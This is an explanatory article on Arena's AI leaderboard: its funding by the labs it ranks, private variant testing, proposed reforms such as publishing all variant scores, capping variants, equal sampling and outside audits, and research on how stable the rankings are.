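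TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* raises a conflict of interest. Arena ranks OpenAI, Google and their rivals, and labs like these are also its customers, so it might hesitate to publish an embarrassing result or enforce a rule against a company that pays it. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that customers pay according to how many evaluations, battles and votes they use, so Arena's income grows when labs test more.

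Arena replies that it is neutral by design, which it calls "structural neutrality". When it announced its October funding, it argued that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use, and that it was taking on this role. It has some real safeguards, such as anonymous voting and a rule that it publishes every released model's score. Arena also claims in its policy that "anyone can audit our leaderboard using publicly released data", since the ranking code is open and a changelog records changes to the method.

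Arena also has a commercial reason to be honest, because a ranking that labs could buy would soon be worthless to them. This is a fair argument, but credit-rating agencies, which charge the companies whose bonds they rate, made it too before 2008 and still gave excellent ratings to many bad mortgage securities.

There is no evidence that Arena has changed a score for a customer. A conflict of interest is more likely to affect its rules, and could do so without any dishonesty. For example, limiting the number of private variants could directly reduce the amount of testing Arena can sell. But revenue can't fully explain Arena's position on variants. In its spring 2025 reply to Singh and colleagues, months before it launched the paid service, Arena promised to let all labs test several variants at once. Arena's April 2026 policy doesn't mention payment, so readers can't tell whether paying customers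 get anything on the public site that others don't. Arena could clarify this by adding a sentence to the policy.

### What each reform would fix

Critics have proposed four main reforms, which deal with different problems. The last column gives Arena's position under its April 2026 policy.

| Reform | What it would fix | What it would leave | Arena's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score | Readers could see how many models a lab tried and allow for luck | The lab could still release the voters' favourite | Not adopted, but scores first tested in private start as "preliminary" |
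| Limit the number of variants | Less luck, and a smaller advantage for labs that test most | Unequal data from public models | Not adopted; every lab may test several |
| Equal sampling | More equal access to prompts and votes | Data that labs have already collected | Partly adopted, with exceptions for new and leading models |
| Outside audit | Private tests, filters and the treatment of customers would be open to checking | What voters reward | Partly adopted through open code and some public data |

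Publishing every score would be the most informative of these and the least intrusive, since labs could keep testing as they liked. It might also discourage them from trying unusual ideas on Arena, because a bad score would become news. Arena could reduce this problem by publishing the scores only after a model is released, without describing the variants. A reader who learned that a model was the best of 27 variants could adjust its score for that selection, which is impossible today.

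A limit on how many variants a lab can test would change labs' behaviour more directly. In the earlier calculation for variants that really differ, a lab gains 42 points over its average variant by testing 27, but only 18 by testing three. Most of that 24-point difference reflects a real preference among voters, so a limit of three would make the contest fairer partly by giving people models that Arena's voters like less. A rule such as You-Rank-We-Rank, adapted so that labs commit before they see any votes, would remove much of the luck without this drawback.

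Equal sampling would mainly affect how much training data labs receive, since a high rank now brings a lab extra prompts. Sampling should not be strictly equal, though, because a new model needs more battles than one with 80,000 votes. Arena's exception for new models is therefore easier to justify statistically than its exception for leading ones.

Rules for retiring models belong to the same reform. Arena's policy gives reasons for retiring a model, such as the lab having a newer one in the same series or several labs offering cheaper and strictly better ones. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that removing one influential model can reorder much of a ranking. Arena publishes a list of retired models, which at least lets outsiders look for such effects.

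The same paper shows what an outside audit of public votes can achieve. In a release of 57,477 Arena battles, removing five particular battles would have put a different model first, which mostly confirms that the leading models were tied. Across the seven collections of comparisons that Oyarhoseini and colleagues studied, reversing two neighbouring models by more than the margin of error took on average 13 times as many changes.

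No one can audit the current ranking in this way using public data, because the released votes are more than a year old. Public data also doesn't include the private tests. An independent auditor with confidential access could count each lab's variants, check that ranked and released models match, and see whether labs' scores rise when they become customers. People acting in bad faith could also distort the votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness in arena-style rankings generally, so the auditor should check for such distortion too. Arena could pay for the audit out of its revenue, but someone else should choose the auditor.

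None of these reforms reduces the jump in reward between second and first place, which drives the race in Chen and colleagues' game. Arena could make the jump smaller by changing how it presents the results. Before November 2025, models too close to separate based on the votes could share first place, so a lab in that group had less to gain from a few more points. However, shared places create a new jump at the edge of the group, where a lab just outside has a strong incentive to get in. Showing expected win rates beside the scores would avoid this because readers would see that the first model beats the second 51% of the time, although journalists could still announce a single winner.
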